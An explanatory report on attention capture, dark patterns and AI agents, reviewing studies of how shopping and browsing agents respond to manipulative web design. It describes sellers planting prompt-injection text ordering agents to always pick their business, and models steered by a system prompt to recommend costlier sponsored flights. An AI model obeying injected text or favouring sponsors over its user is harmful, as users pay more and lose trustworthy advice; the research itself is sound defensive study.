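# Attention capture and AI agents: agents as targets, as instruments and as shields

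## What is attention capture, and where do AI agents come in?

Attention capture is design that takes or holds a person's attention for someone else's benefit, beyond what the person would choose on reflection. Examples include video sites that play the next clip unasked and apps that send notifications to bring users back. It is part of the attention economy, in which services compete for people's attention and sell access to it, mostly to advertisers. AI agents are systems built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. They read pages, compare offers, buy things and write messages, so they now stand between people and the companies that want their attention.

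"Attention" is also the name of a calculation inside language models that sets how much weight each piece of the input gets when the model predicts the next word. In this report, the word has its economic sense unless otherwise noted.

### Scarce attention, and how it came to be for sale

The Nobel-winning economist Herbert Simon made the basic argument in a 1971 essay on organisations and information, which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. Just as more rabbits leave less lettuce, more information leaves less attention, because someone has to read whatever arrives. Simon concluded that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that people need some way to divide the little attention they have.

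Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. Simon told friends to include their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them. If the paper sells for $3 and takes an hour to read, the full cost to a reader who values an hour at $30 is $33. The sender bears little of that cost, and so has no strong reason to send less.

Simon drew from this the design rule that a machine or an office saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention*, a short essay on Simon's talk, quotes two ways to do this. The system can store material that others would otherwise have to receive, or condense it into something quicker to read. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's cautionary tale of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world affairs were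 busy. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials, including the minister, could read the additional messages.

Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, thought Simon was too keen to throw information away. Deutsch wanted some redundancy, so that no single bottleneck could lose something important. The same worry applies to anyone who lets one AI system do all their reading.

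Simon had in mind organisations that want to spare their own staff, but a service funded by advertising has the opposite interest. *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis, 2023) describes attention as a currency, in that users give their time in exchange for the service and the company sells that time on. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that frequent, long visits leave room for more ads, and that the company can personalise each ad using what people reveal during those visits. Companies therefore track clicks and session length. They also run A/B tests, showing different users different versions of a page and keeping the version that scores better.

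The software that chooses what to show next works from similar signals. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, points out that such systems infer what people want from what they do, so they pick up the preferences people act on and miss the ones people wish they had. If someone watches three more videos at one in the morning and regrets it at seven, the system treats those three views as evidence that they want more videos.

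### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface or conversational design that steers a user into a choice against the user's own goals. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the idea in 2010 with an online gallery of examples. Many researchers now prefer the terms "deceptive" or "manipulative" design. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, a study of AI agents on manipulative websites, sort the patterns into six types, adapted from an earlier survey of shopping sites:

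- Sneaking adds a cost or a commitment without clear consent. A florist's checkout opens with the dearest bouquet and premium shipping already selected.
- Urgency puts the buyer under artificial time pressure, for instance with a countdown timer on an offer that will still be there tomorrow.
- Misdirection uses looks or wording to push one option and obscure the rest. The button for declining a discount might read "No thanks, I like paying more", a trick known as confirmshaming.
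- Social proof plays on people's tendency to follow others. A hotel page claims that 23 people are looking at the same room, and the number is made up.
- Obstruction makes an unwelcome choice laborious, as when a subscription takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel.
- Forced action demands something extra before the user can get on with the task, such as opening an account to buy a single ticket.

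Several of these can also be used honestly. "Two seats left" is useful to a traveller if it is true, but the traveller can't tell from the page whether it is. Researchers usually use the designer's intent to decide what counts as deceptive. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026), a review of the field, separates deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", which are bad designs by people who didn't know better. Cuvin and colleagues also require intent, and use it to distinguish dark patterns from ordinary advertising, which openly tries to persuade but is barred by law and convention from deceiving. They also require the trick to be part of the interface itself, which excludes phishing emails.

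Intent is hard to observe from outside, though. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), a critical legal article, cites writers who attribute many supposed dark patterns to the difficulty of interface design, or to designers who copied an established technique into the wrong place. Experiments can avoid this problem by measuring the effect. Researchers give people or agents a task that exposes them to the pattern, then count how often the outcome is the one the pattern favours. This doesn't reveal the designer's motives, but it measures the effect that matters to a user who paid for premium shipping.

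### Patterns that aim at time

Dark patterns can take money, data or attention from people. Early work concentrated on money and data. Of the twelve patterns in Brignull's original list, Monge Roffarello and colleagues count only disguised ads as mainly about attention. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), Lukoff and colleagues suggested the name "attention capture dark patterns" for those that target attention. Monge Roffarello and colleagues then searched the literature systematically, narrowed 1,334 records to 43 papers, and identified eleven types from them.

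Infinite scroll and autoplay are the best-known examples. Infinite scroll loads more content whenever the user nears the bottom of the page, so the user never reaches an end. Autoplay starts the next video without the user choosing it. Both remove a moment when the user might have stopped, and both can work without an immediate sale or a false statement. That is the main difference from the florist's checkout page, where the trick succeeds once, at payment, and the victim could in principle point to the false or hidden item.

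Some attention-capture patterns deceive users. Monge Roffarello and colleagues include fake social notifications in this group, along with "time fog", in which a video service hides how long someone has been watching. Others, such as recommendations for guilty pleasures, work by tempting users. The boundary between attention capture and other dark patterns is not firm. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, classifies attention capture as one of many deceptive designs, one that traps users into staying longer than they meant to.

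These designs are common. Chen and colleagues examined all 17 services that the European Union had then designated as very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers opened accounts as teenagers and catalogued features that seemed built to prolong use. They found 583 instances of 63 designs, with about twice as many on social media platforms as on the rest, but did not measure how much time each one added. Some evidence of the designs' effects comes from YouTube. According to a summary in *A Necessary Evil* (2026), Lukoff and colleagues found that autoplay and recommendations weakened people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported more deliberate viewing.

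The phrase "beyond what the person would choose" makes the concept hard to apply, because viewing time alone doesn't show whether someone was trapped or enjoying a good film. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* argues that it is unclear whether regulators could legally prohibit features that encourage binge watching but deceive no one, and that broad bans would make designers more cautious and interfaces worse.

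In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's infinite scroll and other design features breach the EU's Digital Services Act, because they could push people into what it called "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In November the Commission also found fault with TikTok's recommendation system. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to preferences that users state outright, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok disputes this finding too, and neither is final. A Commission official told journalists that the inquiry was addressing a business model built on engagement, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit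 holes’* (Martin, 2026).

### What an agent does on a web page

All of this assumes that a person is at the screen, but the visitor is increasingly an AI agent. Lazar describes an agent as a system built around a language model that calls on other software when needed, checks the results, and decides on the next step without supervision. A chat assistant that only answers questions does little of this, but it becomes an agent once it can open a browser and press buttons.

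The agent uses a web page by running a loop. It takes in the current state of the page, compares that with the user's instruction, and picks one action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going back. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the loop repeats until the agent reports that the task is done or reaches a limit. Cuvin and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps in their tests.

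The page can reach the model as plain text, as the underlying code, or as a screenshot. Some agents that use screenshots give the coordinates they want to click, while others get an image with a number on each clickable element and reply with the number they choose. The format affects what can mislead the agent. A system that reads only text isn't influenced by a huge green button beside a faint grey one. An agent may overlook a pre-ticked insurance box in a crowded screenshot, but the page code can explicitly mark it as ticked.

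Whatever the format, the agent gets most of its information about the offer from the seller's page. That page mixes the price and conditions with persuasion, and the model has to tell them apart.

### Three roles in one flight booking

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a sensible flight to Mumbai, at a reasonable price and with no extras.

The agent can be a target. For example, it may open an airline's site where the designers have pre-selected a paid seat and travel insurance and put a countdown above the fare. They built the page for human customers, but the agent now makes the choice, and if it leaves the boxes ticked, the traveller pays for the extras. In experiments by Cuvin and colleagues, the design patterns tested steered most of the agents more often than they steered people, though those agents have since been superseded.

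The agent can also be an instrument, even when the airline's page contains no trick. The company that runs the assistant may earn a commission from certain airlines and tell the model so in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with a prompt that encouraged the model to favour the sponsors but did not order it to. Of the 23 models tested, since overtaken by newer ones, 18 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. In a re-run of the test in *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one $500 to $700, so a traveller who took the advice would overpay by $500 to $1,000. Commercial assistants have so far been more careful in their documented practice, labelling ads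 and setting them apart from the answer, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes.

The agent can also be a shield. It unticks the boxes, ignores the countdown, compares fares regardless of who pays commission, and returns two or three flights with their full prices. That would pass Simon's test, since the agent has read a great deal and passed on very little. Lazar calls agents of this kind "attention guardians" and mainly has social media in mind. The user describes in words what is worth seeing, and the guardian filters the feed to match. "Attention shield" is a looser term for software that filters, delays, reorders or warns in this way.

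An AI agent can play all three roles in a single booking. It might act as a shield by removing the airline's insurance offer, then as an instrument by recommending the airline that pays its owner. Even an agent that serves only the user is a potential target, because it has to read sellers' pages to filter them and is exposed to whatever the sellers have put there.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), a proposal for rebuilding the web around agents, describes a three-way conflict over advertising. Publishers want agents to pass their ads on to human readers. The companies that run the agents earn nothing from those ads and have their own revenue plans. Users would mostly prefer answers without ads. The proposal considers having publishers share ad revenue with the agent companies, or legally requiring agents to carry the ads, but concedes that neither would be politically easy. Under either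 remedy, agent companies would be paid or required to show users ads they would rather not see.

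## Do AI agents end the scarcity of attention, or move it?

The scarcity Simon described comes from the limits of human readers. An AI agent reads a page in seconds and doesn't get bored. If people hand their reading to agents, the shortage and the business of selling attention might both disappear. Researchers who have considered this mostly expect some shortage to remain, but they disagree about what will be scarce.

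### Feedback, agents' attention or intentions

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) starts from the effort that communication takes. Someone who wants a new tax adviser may stay with the old one because explaining their finances again is tedious. An assistant that already knows those finances could approach fifty advisers in an afternoon. Today there are far more businesses than anyone has time to research, and advertising directs people to a few of them. The Microsoft researchers argue that once assistants can deal with millions of businesses, attention becomes "a less constrained resource" and the algorithm that matches assistants with businesses matters more.

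Rothschild and colleagues expect good human feedback to become scarce instead. An agent can check that a hotel has a pool, but only the guests know whether they slept well. Businesses need that knowledge to improve, and agents need it to tell good services from poor ones. The result would be what they call a "preference economy", in which businesses offer better prices or service to attract early customers whose feedback then brings in others. They think this is most likely in an open "web of agents", where any assistant can deal with any business. If a few companies control which businesses an assistant can find, much as app stores do on phones, they think some form of paid ranking is "very likely".

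Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Web*, expect attention to stay scarce, with agents' attention taking the place of people's. Agents depend on outside services, such as flight searches, payment systems and databases. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which gives agents a common way to connect to these services, make it easy to add more. As the number of services grows, no agent can try them all, so services compete to be selected, as websites once competed for clicks. Yang and colleagues call this the agent attention economy. They suggest it will develop its own advertising, including auctions for rank, referral networks between agents, and ads matched to an agent's current task. Services would earn a fee each time an agent used them. This is a hypothesis about a market that barely existed when they wrote.

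In *Beware the Intention Economy*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) are more concerned with what users tell their assistants. People describe their plans to an assistant, often with their reasons, well before they visit a shop. Chaudhary and Penn expect companies to collect and trade these signals, as an extension of the attention economy. Suppose a traveller mentions in January that a cousin is getting married in Mumbai in May. The remark suggests a need for a flight, a hotel and perhaps a new suit. Instead of buying attention for a chance to create a wish, a seller could buy the remark, learn of the wish months early and reach the traveller, or the traveller's agent, before anyone else.

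These forecasts could all come true together. A platform could sell places on agents' shortlists, base the price on what it knows about each user's plans, and use feedback to keep the worst sellers out. The main disagreement is whether agents can examine so many offers that no seller needs to pay to be included.

### Choices that people keep

Human attention will stay scarce wherever people still choose for themselves. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can safely hand a choice to an agent when they can state their preference in advance, the agent can check the result, and a mistake would be minor or reversible. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none. Choosing tonight's film is low-stakes but still suits an agent badly, because few people can specify what they are in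 the mood for and no agent can verify that they enjoyed it.

The choices people are most likely to keep making themselves include films, music and novels, whose makers depend heavily on holding attention. The researchers work at Spotify, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. For routine purchases, they expect sponsored placements to become less effective because no person sees the list. Sellers would have to influence the agent through data it can read, such as product attributes or service guarantees, and it would be hard to tell whether that data reflected real quality or paid influence.

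For many decisions, the agent draws up a shortlist and the person picks from it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even an honest shortlist can leave a buyer worse off. Buyers in the model give too much weight to whichever stands out, price or quality, and which one stands out depends on the products they are comparing.

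In an invented example, a buyer values a premium blender at $100 and used to pay $60 for it, after comparing it with a flimsy one that made its quality stand out. An assistant now searches more widely and recommends the two best deals for this buyer, the premium blender, now $58, and a mid-range one that the buyer values at $80 and that costs $42. The premium blender is still the better deal, with a gain of $42 against $38, but beside a decent rival its higher price stands out. If the buyer gives quality only three quarters of its true weight, the premium blender seems to offer $75 − $58 = $17 and the other $60 − $42 = $18. The buyer switches and gains $38, $2 less than before, although the assistant ranked both products correctly and the better one became cheaper.

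Letting the agent make the purchase removes this distortion. But sellers then adjust their prices, and Guo and colleagues find cases in which the AI design the platform prefers leaves buyers as a group worse off than they would be without AI. Their model also gives the AI perfect knowledge of what each buyer values, which no real assistant has.

### The attention lemons problem

Agents can damage the websites they read even if they serve their users well. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) adapts a classic argument about used cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only for average quality, so the owners of sound cars get too little for them. In Hasan's model, visits by people are the sound cars and visits by agents are the lemons.

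An advertiser values a view by a person at v and a view by an agent at nothing, since the agent has no wish to buy. The advertiser knows what share of all traffic comes from agents, a, but can't tell which views these are. Competition between advertisers then sets a single price for every view, equal to its average value:

p(a) = (1 − a)v

Suppose a human view is worth 2 cents and a publisher gets a million visits a month. If all the visitors are people, the publisher earns $20,000 a month. If agents make a quarter of the visits, the price per visit falls to 1.5 cents and the publisher's income to $15,000. If they make 60 per cent, the price is 0.8 cents and the income $8,000. If the site costs $10,000 a month to run, it closes once agents make more than half the visits.

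Advertisers break even throughout. When the price is 1.5 cents, they gain half a cent on each view by a person and lose 1.5 cents on each view by an agent. People account for three times as many views as agents, so the gains and losses cancel out. The loss falls on publishers, all in the same proportion. The price depends on the traffic of the whole market, so a local newspaper that only people read gets the same 1.5 cents per view as a site with many agent visitors.

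Blocking the agents doesn't bring the old price back, because advertisers can't verify that the remaining visitors are people. Suppose the publisher above turns away its 250,000 agent visits, and two in five of those users come back in person. It then sells 850,000 views at 1.5 cents each and earns $12,750, which is less than before, and it still has to pay for the blocking. If it could prove that its visitors were human, it would get the full 2 cents per view and earn $17,000. Hasan's result therefore depends on how hard it is to prove that visitors are human, and a reliable test would undo much of it.

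In the model, charging agents for access is always better than blocking them or doing nothing. That conclusion depends on the AI company having no good substitute for the publisher's content. If an answer is worth 5 cents to the company with this publisher's article and 4 cents with a rival's, the company will pay this publisher at most 1 cent. Hasan's example is an agent that needs the methods section of a particular paper in *Nature*, which it can't get from a video site. A website that rewrites other people's news can charge much less, because the company can get similar content elsewhere.

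The model also implies that people use agents too much, because each user compares the time saved with the trouble of delegating and ignores the lost advertising value. Hasan proposes a fee on each delegated visit, equal to v minus the AI company's profit on that visit. If the profit is half a cent, the fee would be 1.5 cents. This calculation counts the value of a view to advertisers as a benefit to society, so anyone who thinks a lot of advertising captures attention against people's interests would set the fee lower.

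Hasan also derives a tipping point, a share of agent traffic beyond which no publisher covers its costs and the ad-funded market collapses. The derivation assumes that no publisher could survive on access charges alone, so it isn't evidence that the web is heading for collapse. Hasan doesn't test the model on data either, and concedes that shopping agents would change the formula because they have something to buy. If advertisers valued an agent's view at w, the average value of a view would become (1 − a)v + aw, and the loss would shrink as w rose. The advertising that Yang and colleagues expect would raise w, and could keep publishers in business by making agents worth influencing.

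### A web that doesn't live on human views

Publishers also face a simpler problem, because many readers never reach their sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites a figure from Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the web's traffic. By mid-2025, the software Anthropic uses to collect pages was fetching 73,000 pages for every reader it sent back. The old arrangement, in which search engines copied pages and sent publishers visitors in return, had largely broken down in that case.

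Under several proposals, agents would pay for what they read. In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced a charge for each page fetched. Rothschild and colleagues expect very small payments to become practical because the main obstacle has been the nuisance of approving each one, which two agents could handle without their users. In their example, an assistant buys only the parts of a New York Times story that are new to its user, based on what the user has already read.

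*Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes that an agent should owe whatever its user would owe, and it rejects a charge on every request. Ordinary personal reading would stay free up to a set number of requests, and heavier or commercial use would need a subscription measured in tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies already bill their customers. People would also commission and pay for content, so that somebody wanted each AI-written text.

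The principle fits subscription sites well but ad-funded ones badly. A free article makes money when people see the ads, but an agent can use a person's free access without that person seeing them. Billing by the token also gives publishers a reason to be long-winded, which would add to the excess of information that Simon described. Even so, any of these schemes would weaken the link between a publisher's income and the hours that people spend on its pages.

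### Do agents have attention to spare?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tests how agents cope with many offers in a simulated market where AI agents act as both customers and businesses. *The Agentic Economy* had ten authors, eight of whom also worked on this study. The larger version of the market has 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays for one of them.

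An order is worth twice the average price of its items to the customer if it includes every required item and extra, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a customer wants flautas, which cost $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. A complete order is worth $22, so the customer gains $12 by buying it for $10, but loses $10 by paying that price at a restaurant without music. The researchers define consumer welfare as the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

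When the system gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, the stronger models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the extras. This supports Rothschild and colleagues' point that the matching algorithm matters a great deal.

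The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. The agents did worse with more results, although an agent with attention to spare should do at least as well. Consumer welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they saw, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and gained nothing from doing so.

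Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists led agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early. The agents took the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever took the third. The low end of that range was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which chose the third offer 13 per cent of the time. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cooking well. Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a better one is on its way.

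The team also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards, some made up large numbers of happy customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, planting text that the agent may mistake for an instruction, such as an order to always choose their restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a strong injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the cheating business.

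All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-5 ran with minimum reasoning, which probably lowered its performance. The agents were simple, the search matched only keywords, and the researchers say the decline may come partly from their design. The figures are therefore poor estimates of how today's agents would do.

Later experiments also tested how the order of options affects agents' choices. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, and presented each choice in two orders. Five small models nearly always took whichever hotel came first, while the other 23 weighed the options. The models did better than the Microsoft results might suggest, but they saw all the options at once and never had to wait for a slower seller. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), however, finds a strong preference for early items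 among AI shopping agents.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested newer buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a market small enough to read in full. Ten real data tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, each with a description of at most 300 characters. AI agents acting for the sellers could rewrite these descriptions every round and were told only to get their tool chosen more often. The researchers had already run every tool on every product, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best tool could answer 92 per cent of the questions, and four could answer none.

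The buyers kept choosing well with four of the five seller models. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied each other's claims until the buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. The buyers then picked by position in the list, and their success rate fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from random choice.

These buyers could easily read all ten short descriptions, which fit on a single page, but they lacked text worth trusting. The experiment had also deliberately withheld vendor names and usage counts so that no buyer could go by reputation. Human feedback, which Rothschild and colleagues expect to become precious, would have given buyers the trustworthy information they lacked. The result fits their forecast, although the experiment didn't test whether feedback would have saved the market.

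### What a place on the shortlist is worth

Even an agent that makes no mistakes has a reason not to examine every offer. If examining one offer costs a tenth of a cent in computing, examining 300 costs 30 cents. That is trivial for someone buying a $900 laptop but too much for someone buying a light bulb. So, at least for small purchases, a careful agent will examine only some of the offers.

Suppose an agent examines 10 of 300 offers, a sale earns the seller $30, and one examined offer in ten leads to a sale. Being examined is then worth up to $30 × 1/10 = $3 per query. If the agent picked its ten at random, a seller would be examined in one query out of 30 on average, so a guaranteed place would add $2.90. Sellers already pay search engines for clicks for this reason, and they would have the same reason to pay whoever controls an agent's shortlist.

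A seller would bid at most $3 for a place on the shortlist. In Google's search ad auctions, as Yang and colleagues describe them, each winner pays the next-highest bid, which may be well below what the place is worth to the winner. But if many similar sellers compete, the bids approach $3. At that price, ten places cost $30, which is all the sellers together earn from the one sale that results. The shortlist's owner would collect the whole margin, and sellers would have to raise prices to get any of it back.

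If the agent examined all 300 offers, nobody would need to pay for a place. Each offer would sell once in 300 queries on average, and being read would be worth 10 cents and cost nothing. Sellers would still want the $30, so they would spend their money on influencing how the agent chooses among the offers.

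## Do dark patterns built for people work on AI agents?

The web is already full of designs that steer people, and sellers may also be able to use them to influence agents. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and partner agencies abroad found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76 per cent of the websites and apps they examined. An agent on those sites encounters the same countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes as a person does. It isn't in a hurry and probably can't be embarrassed, so some of the pressure might not affect it, but it can still overlook a pre-ticked box.

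Researchers compare agents with people by their susceptibility rate, the share of test runs in which the agent or person does what the pattern's designer wanted. The results conflict. Agents had about twice the human rate in one set of tests and roughly the same rate in another, and some researchers report that familiar sales techniques mostly fail on agents.

### Agents and people on the same pages

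DECEPTICON, Cuvin and colleagues' test collection, has 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30. AI models built the websites for 600 of them and added one dark pattern to each task. The models produced 1,990 candidates, and human checkers removed those that were broken, unsolvable or repetitive. The other 100 tasks use archived copies of real sites. Every task is possible to finish while avoiding the dark pattern.

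Each of the 600 tasks also has a version without the dark pattern. On these versions, the agents finished at least 98.7 per cent of tasks and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the patterns caused the failures.

The researchers tested six agents. Four used the same simple software with different models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their susceptibility rates on the 600 tasks were 71 to 79 per cent. Two ready-made agents were somewhat less susceptible, at 68 per cent for Magnitude running Claude Sonnet 4 and 60 per cent for Browser Use running o3. On the real sites, the six ranged from 55 to 71 per cent. The paper's headline figure of "over 70%" therefore fits the four simple agents on the generated sites better than the other results.

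The team also recruited 200 people online, gave them the same instructions and didn't mention dark patterns. Their susceptibility rate was 31 per cent on the generated sites and 33 per cent on the real ones.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the live websites of 55 companies, including Starbucks and IKEA. A browser extension inserted a dark pattern into each page as it loaded, so everyone encountered the same trick on an otherwise genuine site. SusBench has 313 tasks and 123 inserted dark patterns of nine types.

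Twenty-nine people took part in person, believing the study was about online shopping, and 25 of them thought the patterns came from the companies. The 29 participants had a susceptibility rate of 32.5 per cent. The five agents' rates ranged from 31.7 to 37.6 per cent, and statistical analysis found no overall difference between agents and people. The participants were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online, so other groups might be more susceptible.

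The table gives susceptibility rates by pattern, in per cent. The last column runs from the least to the most susceptible agent.

| Test | Pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON, generated sites | Sneaking | 55 | 50–86 |
| | Obstruction | 44 | 86–100 |
| | Forced action | 34 | 46–72 |
| | Misdirection | 23 | 47–66 |
| | Urgency | 23 | 50–88 |
| | Social proof | 18 | 60–94 |
| SusBench | Hidden information | 82 | 85–92 |
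| | Preselection | 56 | 63–87 |
| | Trick wording | 53 | 48–66 |
| | Disguised ad | 40 | 16–55 |
| | Confirmshaming | 15 | 3–17 |
| | Pop-up ad | 14 | 0–35 |
| | Fake social proof | 9 | 6–7 |
| | Forced action | 8 | 8–17 |
| | False hierarchy | 0 | 0–5 |

In SusBench, people and agents were both susceptible to hidden information, preselection and trick wording. In one planted pattern, "Add Refresh+ for $99.99/yr" was already selected, with "No, thanks" as the alternative. Another offered the buttons "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification". Several participants said they close such things by reflex, without reading them. That works well against a pop-up, but anyone who ignores a preselected subscription ends up paying for it.

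How an agent receives the page also mattered. Browser Use combines screenshots with the page's code and draws a box around each clickable element, while the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic saw only screenshots. Browser Use nearly always found the faint close button on a pop-up ad because the button had a box around it. The screenshot-only agents fell for about a third of the pop-ups.

The boxes made agents more likely to fall for disguised ads. On a Starbucks page, the box enclosed a fake checkout button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. Browser Use fell for more than half of the disguised ads when it ran Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, while the screenshot-only agents fell for 16 per cent.

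### Combined and redesigned patterns

Real sites often use several dark patterns at once. To study this, Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four sites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that the researchers can switch on and off. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern, three times each.

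The average susceptibility rate was 41 per cent, but rates ranged from 12 per cent for Agent-E to 72 per cent for Skyvern. All the agents used the same model, so the surrounding software must account for much of that gap. It controls how much of the page the model receives, and in what form.

The researchers then switched on two, three or four patterns together. Agents finished fewer tasks, and some patterns that had never worked alone began to work. Skyvern, for example, avoided a guilt-inducing pop-up on the health site when it appeared alone, but fell for it and two other obstacles when all three appeared together.

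In another case, Browser Use ignored a political donation ad while fetching the first sentence of a news article. When three intrusive windows were added, it clicked around behind them and pressed "donate now". Ersoy and colleagues suspect that the clutter confused the agent, but they examined only two of about twenty such cases.

The team made eight versions of a pop-up for a premium subscription, changing its code, its appearance or both. One version replaced the words on the buttons with pictures of the same words. With that version, the three agents that had sometimes finished the task finished it less often, and DoBrowser stopped finishing it at all. In most cases, they also accepted the subscription no more often than before. It seems they no longer understood the buttons well enough to press either one.

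This result rests on one pop-up and three runs per version. If it holds more widely, a dark pattern works best on an agent when its buttons are easy to read, and laying out a site clearly for agents also makes its dark patterns easier for them to follow.

Giving agents images didn't reliably help them either. Three agents that could run with or without images all finished fewer tasks with them, and two became more susceptible to dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues found something similar with GLM-4.5V, an openly available model, whose susceptibility was 45 per cent with a text outline of the page and 65 per cent with marked screenshots.

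### Experiments in which persuasion failed

In May 2026 the economist Alex Imas previewed joint research with Leonardo Bursztyn and Brian Jabarian. In *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents*, Imas (2026) wrote that most techniques firms have spent millions of dollars on "don't work with AI agents".

Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) had registered an experiment on this question a few weeks earlier, in *Agentic Marketing*. The three economists planned to offer 200 people 20 choices between two simple lotteries, one plainly better than the other. For example, a coin toss might pay $2 in one lottery and $1 in the other. In half of the choices, a sales technique favors the worse lottery. That lottery might be highlighted, already selected or given a prominent badge, or the better one might come with guilt-inducing wording or extra obstacles. The other half use no sales technique,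 to measure how often people choose the worse lottery anyway. The experiment also shows AI models the same screens.

This is a clean test because one option is indisputably better. But the economists have not posted results in the registry or published a paper, and the preview gives no figures and does not name the models. Although the preview is informed, nobody outside the team can check the finding yet.

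*Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents* (Sabbah and Acar, 2026) tested eight common marketing tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence human buyers. Scarcity warnings and crossed-out prices had mixed effects, and sometimes made the models less likely to choose a product.

*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested leading models on a decision task adapted from one built for people. A nudge is a small change in how options are presented, such as making one the default, that leaves the options themselves unchanged. The models responded to nudges much more strongly than people do, according to *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026).

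The most recent test, from November 2026, falls between these positions. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal on 37 per cent of the trips, but Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42 per cent of the time on average.

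### Why the results differ

A natural guess is that patterns relying on emotion or haste fail on agents, while patterns that hide or preset something succeed. The SusBench results fit this well. One of its pages makes visitors press "Alright, the world's changes have nothing to do with me" to refuse news alerts. Agents had little trouble with this kind of guilt-tripping, but they rarely looked for a hidden fee.

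DECEPTICON's results differ from SusBench's. Its agents fell for urgency in at least half of the runs, and for social proof in 60 to 94 per cent. Newer models can't explain the difference, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested in both. The human rates were also nearly the same in both.

A better explanation is whether the task leaves the choice open. In the SusBench example of fake social proof, a line about other customers appears above two buttons, one to start a free trial and one to decline it. The trial is unrelated to the agent's task of buying a jacket, so the agent declines it.

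An agent that has to buy "the best air fryer" may find two that look alike. It needs some reason to prefer one, and a claim that thousands of people bought one of them looks like a reason. Many of DECEPTICON's patterns seem to have worked this way. In later warnings about urgency and social proof, the researchers told the agent to pick a different item, which suggests that these patterns often promoted one product over another.

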